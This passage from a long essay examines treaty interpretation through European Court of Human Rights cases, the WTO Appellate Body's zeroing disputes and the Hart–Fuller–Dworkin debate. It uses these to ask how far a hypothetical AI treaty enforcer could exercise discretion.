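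The British judge, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, agreed that the Home Secretary had violated Golder's right to respect for his correspondence, but not that Article 6(1) gave Golder a right of access to a court. The majority had argued that safeguards for a trial are useless without a trial. Fitzmaurice replied that such safeguards do not prove a right to a trial, just as safeguards for the King of France would not prove that France has a king.

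His deeper objection was that a treaty, unlike legislation, binds states only because they agreed to it, so an interpreter may add only what the text cannot work without. He thought Article 6(1) worked well without a right of access, as a guarantee for whatever trials took place. The drafters had also removed words that might have given such a right, and Fitzmaurice could think of no better proof that states did not intend to provide it. If the omission had bad consequences, he argued, governments could amend the treaty, and until they did, judges should resolve any serious doubt in a government's favour. The majority did not have to answer the point about the drafts, because they considered the meaning clear enough without the drafting records.

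Another dissenter, Alfred Verdross of Austria, observed that the Convention's list of rights also sets the limits of the Court's jurisdiction, so whenever the judges find a new duty for states, they also extend their own power to judge them. This is a problem for a compromise suggested by the peace treaties opinion of 1950, in which an enforcer reads the parties' duties by their purpose but its own powers by their letter. An AI enforcer with a mandate to uphold "the rights in this treaty" could not do both, because any new duty it found by reading the rights for their purpose would also widen its mandate.

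Britain accepted the result in *Golder*. In *Silver and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a later case about prisoners, the Court noted with satisfaction that Britain had since made substantial changes.

### Words whose meaning moves

The *Golder* majority said that what it found had been in the article from the start. In *Tyrer v United Kingdom* (1978), the Court accepted that the same words can come to forbid more over time. A juvenile court on the Isle of Man had sentenced fifteen-year-old Anthony Tyrer to three strokes of the birch for assaulting an older pupil. Article 3 of the Convention forbids "degrading" punishment. Birching was an old penalty on the island, and many islanders wanted to keep it. But the Court called the Convention a "living instrument" that judges must read in the light of present-day conditions, and said it was bound to be influenced by the penal standards commonly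 accepted among the member states. It held by six votes to one, with Fitzmaurice dissenting, that the birching was degrading.

This goes further than the Vienna rule on later practice, which requires the parties' agreement. In *Tyrer*, the Court counted other states' practice against a government that had not joined in it.

A term's meaning can evolve in this way only if the term is as open as "degrading". States that feared an enforcer would change the meaning of their agreement could protect themselves by writing numbers into it, but a fixed number could produce a bad result in a case nobody foresaw, such as the flooded courthouse.

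### The margin of appreciation

The Court had deferred much more to national authorities in *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), two years before *Tyrer*. Richard Handyside planned to sell *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish book for schoolchildren that included a section on sex. The London police seized copies, magistrates convicted him under the obscenity laws, and the authorities destroyed the books, though editions circulated freely in much of Europe. The Convention protects freedom of expression but permits restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" to protect morals, among other things. The Court found no violation, by 13 votes to 1. It reasoned that European countries had no uniform conception of morals, and that national authorities, who were in direct contact with life in their countries, were usually better placed than an international judge to decide what morals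 required. This margin of appreciation was still subject to the Court's supervision.

There is no formula for the width of the margin. States have no margin on torture. They have little where a restriction affects an intimate part of someone's life, and more where it concerns morals, on which countries differ. The Court also considers whether a national parliament has seriously debated the restriction. The most contentious factor is how far the member states agree. The margin tends to be wide where their laws diverge and narrow where most of them have converged.

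Both doctrines therefore depend on agreement among states. The kind of convergence that made birching "degrading" in *Tyrer* also narrows the margin, so a state can lose room it once had without doing anything differently. In 1986 the Court decided by 12 votes to 3 that Britain did not have to let transsexual people change the sex recorded at their birth, partly because European states had no common approach. It reached the same conclusion by 10 to 8 in 1990 and by 11 to 9 in 1998. In 2002, in *Christine Goodwin*, it unanimously found a violation, although the text of the relevant article had not changed since 1986.

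A state acting within its margin is not in breach, so it can defend its conduct in public and does not need its neighbours to ignore a violation. This makes the margin more respectable than tolerated breach, but also less secure, because the interpreter grants it and can withdraw it. A margin would not cover the six-week detentions, because reasonable disagreement about a 48-hour limit could not extend to six weeks.

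### Votes for prisoners

The longest dispute over the margin of appreciation was about whether prisoners may vote. In Article 3 of the Convention's first protocol, which does not mention prisoners, states undertake to hold free elections that ensure "the free expression of the opinion of the people". A British statute of 1983 bars convicted people from voting while they are "detained in a penal institution", except those imprisoned for contempt of court or an unpaid fine.

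John Hirst, who was serving a life sentence for manslaughter, challenged Britain's ban on voting by convicted prisoners. In Hirst v United Kingdom (No 2), in 2005, the Court decided by 12 votes to 5 that the ban violated the Convention. It accepted the ban's aims of punishing crime and encouraging civic responsibility, but called it a "blunt instrument" because it applied automatically to every convicted prisoner, whatever the offence, the length of the sentence or the person's circumstances. Britain had to stop treating all these prisoners alike, but it did not have to give the vote to every one of them, or even to Hirst. In a second case, in 2010, the Court ordered the government to propose legislation within six months (Strasbourg Observers, 2025).

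*Case of Hora v. the United Kingdom* (2025) gives the Court's own account of what followed, which was mostly delay. In December 2010 ministers told Parliament that compliance was "not a choice: it is a legal obligation", and promised the vote to most prisoners serving less than four years. Two months later the House of Commons backed the existing ban by 234 votes to 22 in a non-binding motion. In 2012 the Prime Minister, David Cameron, said prisoners were not getting the vote under his government. A parliamentary committee recommended in 2013 that prisoners serving less than twelve months should have the vote, but the government introduced no bill. The Committee of Ministers kept urging the government to act, and warned in 2014 that no option retaining the blanket restriction could be compatible with the Convention.

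In November 2017 Britain offered a package that needed no new statute. The UK Government's *Communication from the United Kingdom concerning the case of Hirst (No. 2)* (2017) proposed to:

- let prisoners vote while out of prison on temporary licence, for instance to go to work
- confirm in guidance that people released early under a home curfew could vote
- state on the warrant committing someone to prison that he would lose the vote while inside.

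The Committee of Ministers welcomed the package that December and closed the case a year later, according to the Council of Europe's *Execution of the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights* (2018). The Committee cited the "wide margin of appreciation" and noted that two groups of prisoners who had in effect been unable to vote now could.

### Settlement or tolerated breach?

This was arguably a purposive settlement. The judgment had objected to a rule that made no distinctions between prisoners, and British policy now distinguished those whom the authorities trusted to go out from those they did not. The government said it now interpreted "detained" so that a man who spends the day at work outside is not detained that day. A purposive enforcer might adopt that sort of reading.

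It was also unclear exactly what the Strasbourg court required. In a 2013 case, Lord Sumption, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, pointed out that it let states take the vote away automatically above some threshold of seriousness, but did not let them set that threshold at any prison sentence, and had never explained why. If the line is that fine, a small change in a state's law might be enough to cross it.

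The change was very small, though. The government expected it to affect up to 100 offenders at a time. Michael Hora, the prisoner who brought the later case, compared this with a prison population of more than 90,000. The government answered that his total included about 10,000 foreigners, who were ineligible anyway, and 16,000 people who could already vote. That leaves roughly 64,000 prisoners, and 100 is about one in 640 of them.

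Hora's better argument was that the statute had never applied to people on licence, because someone out of prison is not "detained in a penal institution". On his account, the government had only stopped its own unlawful practice and left untouched the rule the Court had condemned. Prisoners now learned from the warrant that they had lost the vote, but nobody considered whether they should lose it. Adams (2019), in *Prisoners' Voting Rights*, called the changes disappointing and inadequate, and objected that they had bypassed Parliament. The minister who announced them had told the Commons that the bar on convicted prisoners in custody would remain.

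On balance, this looks more like a tolerated breach than a settlement. For years the government admitted that it had a legal duty to change the law, but it faced little more than reprimands and orders to pay costs for not doing so. According to Strasbourg Observers, the Committee of Ministers eventually accepted that legislation was impossible. If so, the margin of appreciation gave the Committee a dignified way to say so.

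But this breach differed from the tolerated kind that supposedly makes states willing to sign human rights treaties. Probably nobody signed the protocol in the 1950s while secretly planning to defy a ruling on prisoners' votes. The duty came from the court's interpretation, five of the seventeen judges dissented, and Parliament openly rejected the result. An enforcer that extends duties by interpretation will sometimes provoke honest resistance as well as the dishonest kind it was set up to overcome.

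The governments on the Committee treated Azerbaijan more harshly. In December 2017, in the same week that they welcomed the British package, they used for the first time their power to send a state back to the Court for disobeying a judgment. Azerbaijan was still holding an opposition politician, Ilgar Mammadov, who was out of prison by the following August. Governments seem to press each other harder over a jailed dissident than over voting rights, although Azerbaijan also had fewer friends on the Committee than Britain did.

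Hora had won three complaints about earlier elections, but he lost the one about the 2019 election, the first after the Committee closed the case. The Court now looked at his own circumstances. He had raped two women and was in prison indefinitely because of the danger he posed. In *Hirst* it had judged the statute without asking whether a better one would still have excluded the applicant. The statute's main rule for British parliamentary elections was the same in both cases. The new approach is defensible, since courts normally decide about people rather than laws in the abstract, but it leaves open whether Britain may take the vote from someone serving 28 days for shoplifting. According to the Court's registry, the Court also noted the lack of general support in Britain for letting serious offenders vote. Twenty years of resistance may therefore have helped to widen the margin.

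The judges granted Britain a margin, for stated reasons, in rulings that anyone can criticise. The governments on the Committee gave it time and finally closed the case. If an AI both interpreted and enforced a treaty, it could still grant a margin, because that is part of interpretation. But the leeway the Committee gave would disappear unless the states deliberately kept a committee of their own between a ruling and its consequences.

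### The governments push back

Governments have tried several times to influence how the Court reads the Convention. In April 2012, at the height of the dispute over prisoners, Britain hosted a conference that produced the Brighton Declaration, in which the member states agreed to write the margin of appreciation into the Convention. They did so through Protocol 15, which added a sentence to the preamble under which states have the primary responsibility for securing the Convention's rights and enjoy a margin of appreciation in doing so, "subject to the supervisory jurisdiction" of the Court. The judges still decide how wide that margin is. Every party had to ratify the protocol, and it came into force only in August 2021.

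The current dispute is mainly about deportation. In May 2025 the leaders of Austria, Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland published an open letter asking whether the Court had extended the Convention too far beyond its original intentions. They complained that the Court's rulings on expelling foreign criminals had protected the "wrong people", according to AP's *Dozens of European nations sign off on new interpretation of rights convention* (2026). That December, when justice ministers met in Strasbourg, 27 of the 46 governments issued a joint statement asking for a narrower reading of "inhuman or degrading treatment". They also asked judges to give more weight to the seriousness of an offender's crime when balancing it against his family life.

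All 46 states then adopted a political declaration by consensus in Chișinău, Moldova, on 15 May 2026. It affirms an "undeniable sovereign right" to control the entry and residence of foreigners, and mentions "return hubs" in third countries as one way to deter irregular migration. Under its most disputed passage, quoted in Anadolu's *Rights groups warn Europe migration declaration could weaken protections*, the threshold for inhuman or degrading treatment should remain "high and constant" to avoid unnecessary constraints on expelling or extraditing people.

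The governments rely on Fitzmaurice's argument about consent and add one about democracy. No parliament can overrule the Court as it could a national court, so a declaration is about the only way governments can tell the judges that they have gone too far. The ministers also warned that neglecting the problem could weaken public confidence in the whole system, as Pala (2026) reports in *Council of Europe ministers warn unresolved migration challenges could erode public trust*. Belgium's foreign minister said the new framework would help governments deport offenders while staying faithful to the Convention's spirit.

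The Court's defenders reply that the Convention exists to restrain governments, so the meaning governments now prefer is poor evidence of its purpose. Chiara Catelli of PICUM, a migrants' rights group in Brussels, told AP that governments were pressuring an independent court to weaken protections, at the risk of sending people to places where they could face torture. Judith Sunderland of Human Rights Watch called the declaration "a deliberate attack" on the Court's integrity. Amnesty International objected that rights are no longer universal if they depend on migration status, and both Amnesty and Human Rights Watch feared that an exception for migrants would spread to other people. An exception to the ban on torture and degrading treatment is the hardest to defend, because the Convention allows none.

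The defenders also have a good answer on consent. Five of the nine governments behind the letter joined the Convention in the 1990s, when *Golder* and *Tyrer* were well-known cases, so they accepted a treaty whose court already read it as a living instrument. The older members had a chance to object as well. Fitzmaurice had urged caution partly because each state could then choose whether to let individuals bring cases, and could let that permission lapse. In 1998 the members made acceptance of such cases compulsory and permanent. This history shows that the states agreed to the method, but not that they agreed to each later extension, and a state can hardly foresee what a living instrument will require of it in thirty years.

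### What the declaration can do

Before the meeting, Britain's Foreign Secretary promised "an updated interpretation" of the Convention, according to Solicitors Journal's *The Chișinău Political Declaration*. Jha (2026) writes in *Soft Words, Hard Borders* that the declaration "changes nothing" in strictly legal terms, since it creates no obligations and amends no treaty. These descriptions are closer than they seem, because the Vienna rule on later agreements about a treaty's meaning does not require those agreements to be binding. Judges may therefore have to take account of the declaration, depending on whether the ministers agreed on what the Convention means or only expressed a shared sentiment.

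"High and constant" can be read in several ways. The threshold for degrading treatment was already high, so a judge could quote the phrase and decide as before. "Constant" might mean that the threshold should be the same for migrants as for anyone else, which Amnesty would welcome. Or it might mean that the threshold should not fall over time, which would contradict *Tyrer* and a 1999 judgment in which the Court said it might in future classify as torture what it had once called merely inhuman. Governments that disagreed about the Court may have been able to reach consensus because the words allow all of these readings.

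The judges will settle it in their next deportation cases, and they remain free to do so. The declaration reaffirms the Court's independence, as Ombudsman Malta's *Council of Europe adopts Chişinău Declaration on migration and human rights* (2026) reports, and Agence Europe's *Council of Europe member states step up pressure on European Court* describes it as encouraging the judges to comply but not forcing them to. The 46 governments were trying to persuade a court they meant to keep, whereas the United States, unhappy with the World Trade Organization's appeal judges, had blocked the appointment of replacements.

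## The WTO Appellate Body: a written limit on interpretation and its failure

The drafters of the European Convention left its judges to devise the margin of appreciation. The states that founded the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995 tried to settle such questions in advance by giving its judges written rules for interpreting the trade agreements. For one kind of dispute, the rules told judges to accept a government's reading even if another was possible.

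### Rulings that the loser could not block

The WTO's 166 members promise one another to limit tariffs, among other things. If one accuses another of breaking a promise, a panel of trade specialists decides the case. Until 2019, either side could appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, where three of its seven members heard each appeal.

A ruling takes effect once the WTO's members adopt it. Under the earlier trade system, adoption required a consensus, so a losing government could block a ruling against it. The WTO's founders reversed this rule, and members now adopt a ruling unless there is a consensus against it. Since that consensus would have to include the winner, adoption is almost automatic. A loser that does not comply can face retaliation, usually higher tariffs on its exports. However, the founders kept the ordinary consensus rule for appointing members of the Appellate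 Body.

Governments that give up a veto want some assurance about how far judges will go. Under Article 3.2 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, the WTO's agreement on procedure, judges must clarify the agreements by the customary rules of interpretation, which in practice means the Vienna rules. Under the same article, rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" in the agreements. Article 19.2 repeats this limit for panels and the Appellate Body. The wording restrains judges less than it seems to, because a judge who finds a surprising duty in a treaty will normally say that it was there from the start, as the majority did in *Golder*.

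Article 17.6(ii) of the Anti-Dumping Agreement goes further. It requires panels to use the customary rules of interpretation, but if a provision "admits of more than one permissible interpretation", the panel must uphold a national measure that rests on one of them. A similar clause in the invented detention treaty would protect a government that re-arrested prisoners at the gate, if "hold" could fairly mean an unbroken stay in a cell.

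This leaves room for different readings, but the parties agreed to it openly and all of them can use it. The *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), from USTR, the office that runs American trade policy, calls the clause key to the acceptance of the rest of the agreement. In 1994 the American government told Congress that the clause would stop panels from rewriting the agreement "under the guise of legal interpretation".

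### How zeroing works

*Dumping* means selling a product abroad for less than its normal value, which is usually its price in the exporter's home market. If dumping harms an industry in the importing country, that country may charge an extra duty up to the *margin of dumping*, the difference between the normal value and the export price.

An exporter makes many sales at different prices, so officials have to combine many comparisons. The United States Commerce Department counted every sale below normal value as a positive amount and every sale above it as zero, a method called *zeroing*. In this invented example, the exporter sells a sheet of steel for $100 at home and makes four sales to America:

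| Export price | Normal value minus export price | With zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | 10 | 10 |
| $95 | 5 | 5 |
| $105 | −5 | 0 |
| $110 | −10 | 0 |
| **Total: $400** | **0** | **15** |

The exporter's average price in America is $100, the same as at home, so there is no dumping without zeroing. Zeroing produces a margin of $15 on sales of $400, or 3.75%. The agreement requires officials to drop an investigation if the margin is below 2%, so the exporter faces a duty here only because of zeroing. Zeroing can also enlarge an existing margin. If the first sale had been at $80, the margin would be $10 on sales of $390 (2.6%) without zeroing and $25 (6.4%) with it.

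By February 2007 the Commerce Department had stopped using zeroing in original investigations, which determine whether to impose a duty. The department still used it in the yearly reviews that set the final amount importers owe, and Mexico challenged this in a dispute over stainless steel.

### One permissible reading or two

The Anti-Dumping Agreement does not mention zeroing. The United States argued that a single sale can be dumped, so the sale at $110 is not dumped and need not cancel the one at $90. It also argued that Japan and several other governments had proposed a ban during the negotiations and failed to get one. USTR also notes that both the United States and the European Union continued zeroing after the agreement was signed.

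The panel in the Mexican case agreed that the text allowed this reading. It reasoned that importers pay the duty on their own purchases, so one who buys at a dumped price should not owe less because somebody else paid more. The panel also relied on the principle of effectiveness, which holds that a treaty should not be read in a way that makes any of its provisions useless. The agreement has an exceptional method for exporters who aim low prices at particular customers, regions or periods, in which officials compare average normal value with each export sale separately. The panel thought the exception would be useless without zeroing, because this method would always give the same answer as the ordinary comparison of averages. In the example above, both give zero.

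The Appellate Body reversed the panel in April 2008. Its ruling, the WTO's *United States* (2008), starts from the definition of dumping that applies throughout the agreement. Several other articles call for a single margin for each exporter, so the judges concluded that dumping depends on how an exporter prices all its sales over a period. That margin is the most the duty can be, and zeroing raises the duty above it. Where negotiators wanted to let officials disregard certain figures, they said so. The judges also thought that zeroing in yearly reviews would let governments evade the ban on it in original investigations, because the first review sets the duties retroactively, from the date they began.

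They also answered the effectiveness argument. The two methods give the same result only if officials use the same average normal value in both, but American rules called for monthly averages in one and an average over the whole period in the other. The failed proposals showed only what some governments had wanted. Japan claimed that negotiators had left out an express ban on zeroing because they thought the new agreement already prohibited it.

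On balance, the Appellate Body's reading seems the better one, since it gives the ceiling a consistent meaning and closes a loophole. But under Article 17.6(ii), a weaker reading can stand if it is permissible. The judges accepted that the Vienna rules could in principle leave a provision with two permissible readings, but held that the provisions in this case "do not admit of another interpretation", so they never applied the clause's second sentence.

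USTR objected that the judges had worked out their own reading and rejected the American one only because it led to a different result. If readings are permissible only when they all lead to the same result, the clause can never affect a ruling. The accusation is a little unfair, because the judges did address the American arguments individually. But a conscientious interpreter who applies the Vienna rules will usually reach one answer, and Article 17.6(ii) requires the same judges who rejected a reading to consider whether it was still reasonable.

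There was good evidence that the American reading was at least reasonable. Five panels disagreed with the Appellate Body about zeroing from 2005 to 2019, although panels generally accepted the ban on zeroing for comparisons of averages in original investigations. In a 2009 statement, USTR quoted an Appellate Body member who had found "arguments of substance made on both sides" in a later zeroing case but still joined the ruling against the United States.

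The Appellate Body also tried to end the panels' resistance. In the Mexican case, it said that judges should decide the same legal question the same way unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. According to *Yet another nail in the coffin of zeroing*, a later panel on Brazilian orange juice followed the Appellate Body, largely to preserve stability and predictability.

Disagreement alone cannot make a reading permissible, or any government with good lawyers would win. But the clause can work if the interpreter is willing to use it. In December 2022, arbitrators in a dispute over Colombian duties on frozen fries held that an interpretation can be permissible even if they would not themselves consider it correct. States that wanted such a clause to bind an AI enforcer could write a test that doesn't depend on the enforcer's opinion. For instance, they could treat a reading as permissible if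 any panel of independent judges had adopted it, which would have allowed zeroing in yearly reviews.

### An override that nobody used

The members kept the power to override the Appellate Body's interpretations. Under Article IX:2 of the agreement that established the WTO, they can adopt an authoritative interpretation of a trade agreement by a three-quarters majority, which today means 125 of the 166 members. They may not use this power to get around the amendment rules.

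WTO members have never used the override. They prefer to decide by consensus, and a government that has just lost a case would struggle to get 124 other votes. In the Mexican case, Chile, the European Communities, Japan and Thailand all argued against zeroing. The override could have helped a large majority that disagreed with the judges, but the United States was in a minority, and many other members liked the reading it objected to.

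The Appellate Body gave weight to some decisions that members took outside this procedure, treating them as later agreements between the parties, as the Vienna rules allow. USTR complained about this too, because it let the judges decide which of the members' statements counted as interpretations.

### The United States stops the appointments

The Appellate Body's members served fixed terms, so it needed new appointments to keep operating, and a single government could block them. The United States blocked appointments for several years, under more than one president. Two more terms expired on 10 December 2019, leaving one member of seven, when an appeal requires three (*U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear*, 2020). All seven seats are now empty.

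Two months later USTR published its full list of complaints. It accused the Appellate Body of inventing obligations, reviewing facts when it had authority only over law, giving opinions on questions a case did not raise, treating its own rulings as binding precedent, and letting members finish cases after their terms had ended. It also complained that the judges routinely missed their 90-day deadline for deciding appeals. Underlying these complaints was the democratic objection that Americans had not agreed to obey rules made by "three individuals sitting in Geneva".

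The complaint about the deadline is the easiest to verify, since 90 is as clear a number as 48. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* reports that the body's defenders pointed to its lack of resources, an excuse the police in the flooded town might also offer. They also pointed to vague wording in the agreements and the flexibility inherent in interpreting any treaty. The United States had itself benefited from some leniency in the Mexican case, when the judges accepted a written argument it had filed almost three hours late.

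A less patient reply, *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020), called the report "sophomoric". It argued that the United States had lost far more WTO cases than anyone else and chronically broke the rules, so its real complaint was that judges would not let it keep its protectionist measures. But the American argument on Article 17.6(ii) is fairly strong, whatever the motive behind it.

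### Appeals into the void

Panels still hear cases, but a government that loses can appeal to the empty Appellate Body. Since nobody can hear the appeal, members cannot adopt the ruling. This in effect restores the veto that the founders abolished in 1995. Governments have filed 25 of these "appeals into the void", four in the past year, according to the head of the WTO's legal division in Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

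The United States has used this route too. In September 2020 a panel found that its tariffs on Chinese goods broke WTO rules. *Was It for This That It Blocked Them for Seven Years?* (Do, 2026), a Korean newspaper report, describes how the United States appealed and the tariffs stayed in place under the next president. An appeal that no one can hear protects a government whether or not its reading of the rules is reasonable, so it gives much more leeway than Article 17.6(ii) was meant to give.

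Some governments have agreed not to appeal into the void. Under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, participants send appeals in disputes with each other to arbitrators, whose decisions bind both sides. WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports 61 participants and two completed appeals, one of them in the frozen fries case. The WTO's Director-General thinks the arrangement is valuable mainly because participants have promised not to appeal into the void. The United States has not joined. Even outside the arrangement, many losing governments accept panel rulings or settle.

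In November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body. The United States refused again and cited 56 examples of the Appellate Body creating new rights or obligations, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The 132 members are more than three quarters of the membership, which is enough to adopt an authoritative interpretation of the agreements but not enough to appoint a judge. Members are also discussing reforms, including making panel rulings final.

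According to Do, the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had complained at Davos in January that WTO officials read the rules so narrowly that much of the intended flexibility was lost. The United States had tried to write some of that flexibility into the text, but the judges decided that the text did not apply. Blocking appointments was the only check that required neither the judges' agreement nor other governments' votes.

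An AI enforcer would not retire, so states that wanted the same check would have to create it, perhaps by making the enforcer's mandate expire every few years unless all of them renewed it. Any state could then end enforcement for everyone by refusing to renew, and the government that holds dissidents for six weeks would have more reason than most to refuse.

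## Dworkin's judge Hercules: does a perfect interpreter have discretion?

In the zeroing cases, the WTO's Appellate Body always settled on a single reading of the text. A superintelligent enforcer might do the same with better justification. If every question about an agreement has a correct answer and the enforcer can find it, the enforcer never has to choose between readings. Legal philosophers have argued about such an interpreter since the 1970s, in a dispute that goes back to a hypothetical ban on vehicles in a park.

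### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart thought general words need a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate with them at all. Around the core is a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which have some features of the standard case and lack others.

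Logic cannot settle a case in the penumbra. A judge can deduce that the rule forbids a toy car only after deciding that a toy car is a vehicle, which is the point in dispute. Someone has to take responsibility for that decision. Hart thought it could still be rational, guided by some idea of what the law ought to be. Like other critics, he considered "literalism", the belief that judges only deduce, a mistake.

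Hart later gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot eliminate the penumbra. One is our "relative ignorance of fact", since nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances. The other is our "relative indeterminacy of aim", since lawmakers have not decided what they would want in cases they did not foresee. Caputo (2026) quotes both reasons in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, in a comparison of legal theory with the training of AI systems.

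Superintelligence would reduce the ignorance much more than the indeterminacy. An enforcer could list thousands of possible floods, riots and epidemics before anyone signed the 48-hour rule. But if the parties have never decided how much effort a flooded police force owes its prisoners, there is no decision for the enforcer to discover. It could ask them, though rivals who had to agree on thousands of answers might never finish negotiating.

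### A truck on a pedestal

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958), the Harvard law professor Lon Fuller imagines local patriots who want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet it isn't obvious that the rule keeps it out. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller had little objection to the account of the penumbra, but denied that language alone fixes the core. On Fuller's account, a noisy car is an easy case only because it would defeat the rule's purpose, whether that was quiet or safety.

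Fuller's other example was a law that fines anyone five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. sits upright, snoring gently. Another man has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Although only the passenger has slept, Fuller asked whether a judge who released him and fined the other man would be unfaithful to the law, and he clearly thought not.

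Purpose does often affect how people read a rule without their noticing. Under the 48-hour rule, a witness who asks the police to lock her in for a week to protect her from a gang is being "held" in the ordinary sense, though few readers would think of her as a victim of the practice the treaty forbids. But Fuller goes too far if he means that a rule's words are never enough to settle a case. A visitor who doesn't know why the park bans vehicles still knows to leave his car outside, and a reader can tell without the preamble that 70 hours is over the 48-hour limit.

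### Strong discretion, and a judge who lacks it

Hart and Fuller both expected judges to use judgement. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked whether that is the same as having a choice. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain the difference with his example of two sergeants. A sergeant ordered to take his most experienced soldiers has to judge who they are, and he can get it wrong because the order sets a standard. Dworkin called this weak discretion. A sergeant told to pick any five men has strong discretion, because he has no standard to follow in choosing them. A second kind of weak discretion is only having the last word, as an umpire does when he rules that a runner reached the base in time.

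This account has used "discretion" to mean strong discretion, which Dworkin denied that judges have in hard cases. One of his main examples was Riggs v Palmer, which relied on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. If such principles are already part of the law, judges are still bound by them when the rules don't settle a case.

No human judge could work out everything such principles require, so in his article "Hard Cases" (1975) Dworkin invented a judge who could. Hercules is "a lawyer of superhuman skill, learning, patience and acumen" (quoted in Fortson's *Was Justice Antonin Scalia Hercules?*, 2021) who knows every past decision that might bear on a case. His position is otherwise ordinary, since Dworkin supposed that he sat "in some representative American jurisdiction", according to Hearsay's *A whimsy inspired by Dworkin*.

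Dworkin described his method most fully in the book *Law's Empire* (1986). Suppose a careless driver injures a family, and the mother, who was at home, suffers a breakdown after seeing them in hospital. Earlier courts have compensated only relatives who were at the scene. Hercules proceeds roughly as follows:

1. He lists principles that might settle the case. Perhaps only relatives at the scene can recover, or perhaps anyone can whose emotional injury the driver should have foreseen.
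2. He discards any that conflict with most of the important precedents or that state no principle of justice. A rule against ever compensating emotional injury would fail here.
3. He checks the survivors against the wider legal and political system.
4. If more than one still fits, he chooses the one that shows the law in its best light morally.

Aristotle's judge tried to decide as the absent lawgiver would have done, but Hercules looks for the best justification of what all the lawgivers and judges have done together, which none of them may have had in mind. Dworkin thought that there is normally one right answer, and that the mother is entitled to it even before a judge finds it.

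### What superintelligence would not supply

A superintelligent enforcer seems like a real Hercules, but we can infer that it would have no strong discretion only if each disputed question has a right answer and all the parties share the principles that yield it. Intelligence helps the enforcer find a right answer but does not guarantee that one exists.

Dworkin accepted that two answers could in theory be equally good, but he thought such ties would be extremely rare in a mature legal system, because so many statutes and precedents bear on every question. This argument is weakest for a new treaty between rivals. The 48-hour rule is a single sentence with a preamble, and there are no precedents for applying it, so several answers to the question about the boat might fit it equally well.

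In the last step of the method, according to Caputo, the "best light" combines abstract justice, apparently as the judge himself sees it, with political fairness, which reflects his community's views. When the two conflict, the judge decides which prevails. Caputo doubts whether a legal system staffed only by Herculeses would apply the law consistently. If two perfect interpreters could disagree, a state would have good reason to ask which one would be the enforcer.

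Even if the enforcer had no strong discretion, it could still have an umpire's discretion, meaning that nobody could reverse its rulings. A government that believed a ruling was wrong would then gain little from hearing that a right answer existed. Hercules worked in an ordinary American jurisdiction, so he presumably had colleagues and a court of appeal that could overrule him.

The need for shared principles is a greater obstacle, and American history provides an uncomfortable example. *Hercules, Abraham Lincoln, the United States Constitution, and the Problem of Slavery* (Levinson, 2012) starts from a book about Northern judges who had to apply the Fugitive Slave Laws of 1793 and 1850. Many of them said they opposed slavery but had a duty to enforce the laws. Dworkin, who reviewed the book in 1975, thought the judges had misunderstood their own legal system. He argued that a community's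 law includes the principles of justice that its rules presuppose, and that the principles behind the Constitution were hostile to slavery.

Most readers today will wish that the judges had agreed with him. But the Constitution was a bargain between states with opposed values, and one of its clauses required the return of people who escaped slavery. The Southern states would hardly have joined the union if they had expected its judges to interpret that clause so that it no longer applied. Rival powers considering an AI enforcer would likewise have to ask which of their own practices a morally superior interpreter might correct. The better the enforcer was at moral reasoning, the more a government with something to hide would fear it, and honest governments might fear it too if they expected to disagree with its morality.

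### Rights without reasons

States can nevertheless agree on rules without agreeing on what justifies them. Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, calls such bargains incompletely theorized agreements. Sunstein (2007), *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, describes two kinds. People who disagree about particulars may agree on an abstract formula such as freedom of speech, which makes it possible to write a constitution, while people who disagree about fundamental principles may agree on a particular practice or the result of a case. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, considers the second kind a source of social stability and a way for people to show one another respect.

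The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1948, is the standard international example. In 1947 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, consulted thinkers around the world to try to find a philosophical basis for it. It sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires and received about sixty replies, according to The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce wrote that critics had already destroyed the theory of natural rights on which earlier declarations rested. The British art historian Herbert Read thought it futile to discuss human rights until people had dealt with the causes of sadism and aggression.

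Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who promoted the survey, drew the hopeful conclusion that people with "basically opposed" theories could still share practical convictions. The philosopher Elinor Gardner discusses the passage. V. Bradley Lewis recounts Maritain's best-known remark on the subject, that we can agree on which rights to protect "provided no one asks us why".

Maritain's remark is weaker evidence about the drafting than its fame suggests. Most members of the UN's Commission on Human Rights, which was preparing the text under Eleanor Roosevelt, apparently did not know that UNESCO was running a survey. The Commission voted 8 to 4 against distributing the results to governments or using them. Pallares Yabur (2018), in *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares*, likewise calls Maritain's part in the drafting marginal. But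 the General Assembly vote is consistent with his remark. Forty-eight countries with very different religions and political systems voted for the Declaration, and none voted against it.

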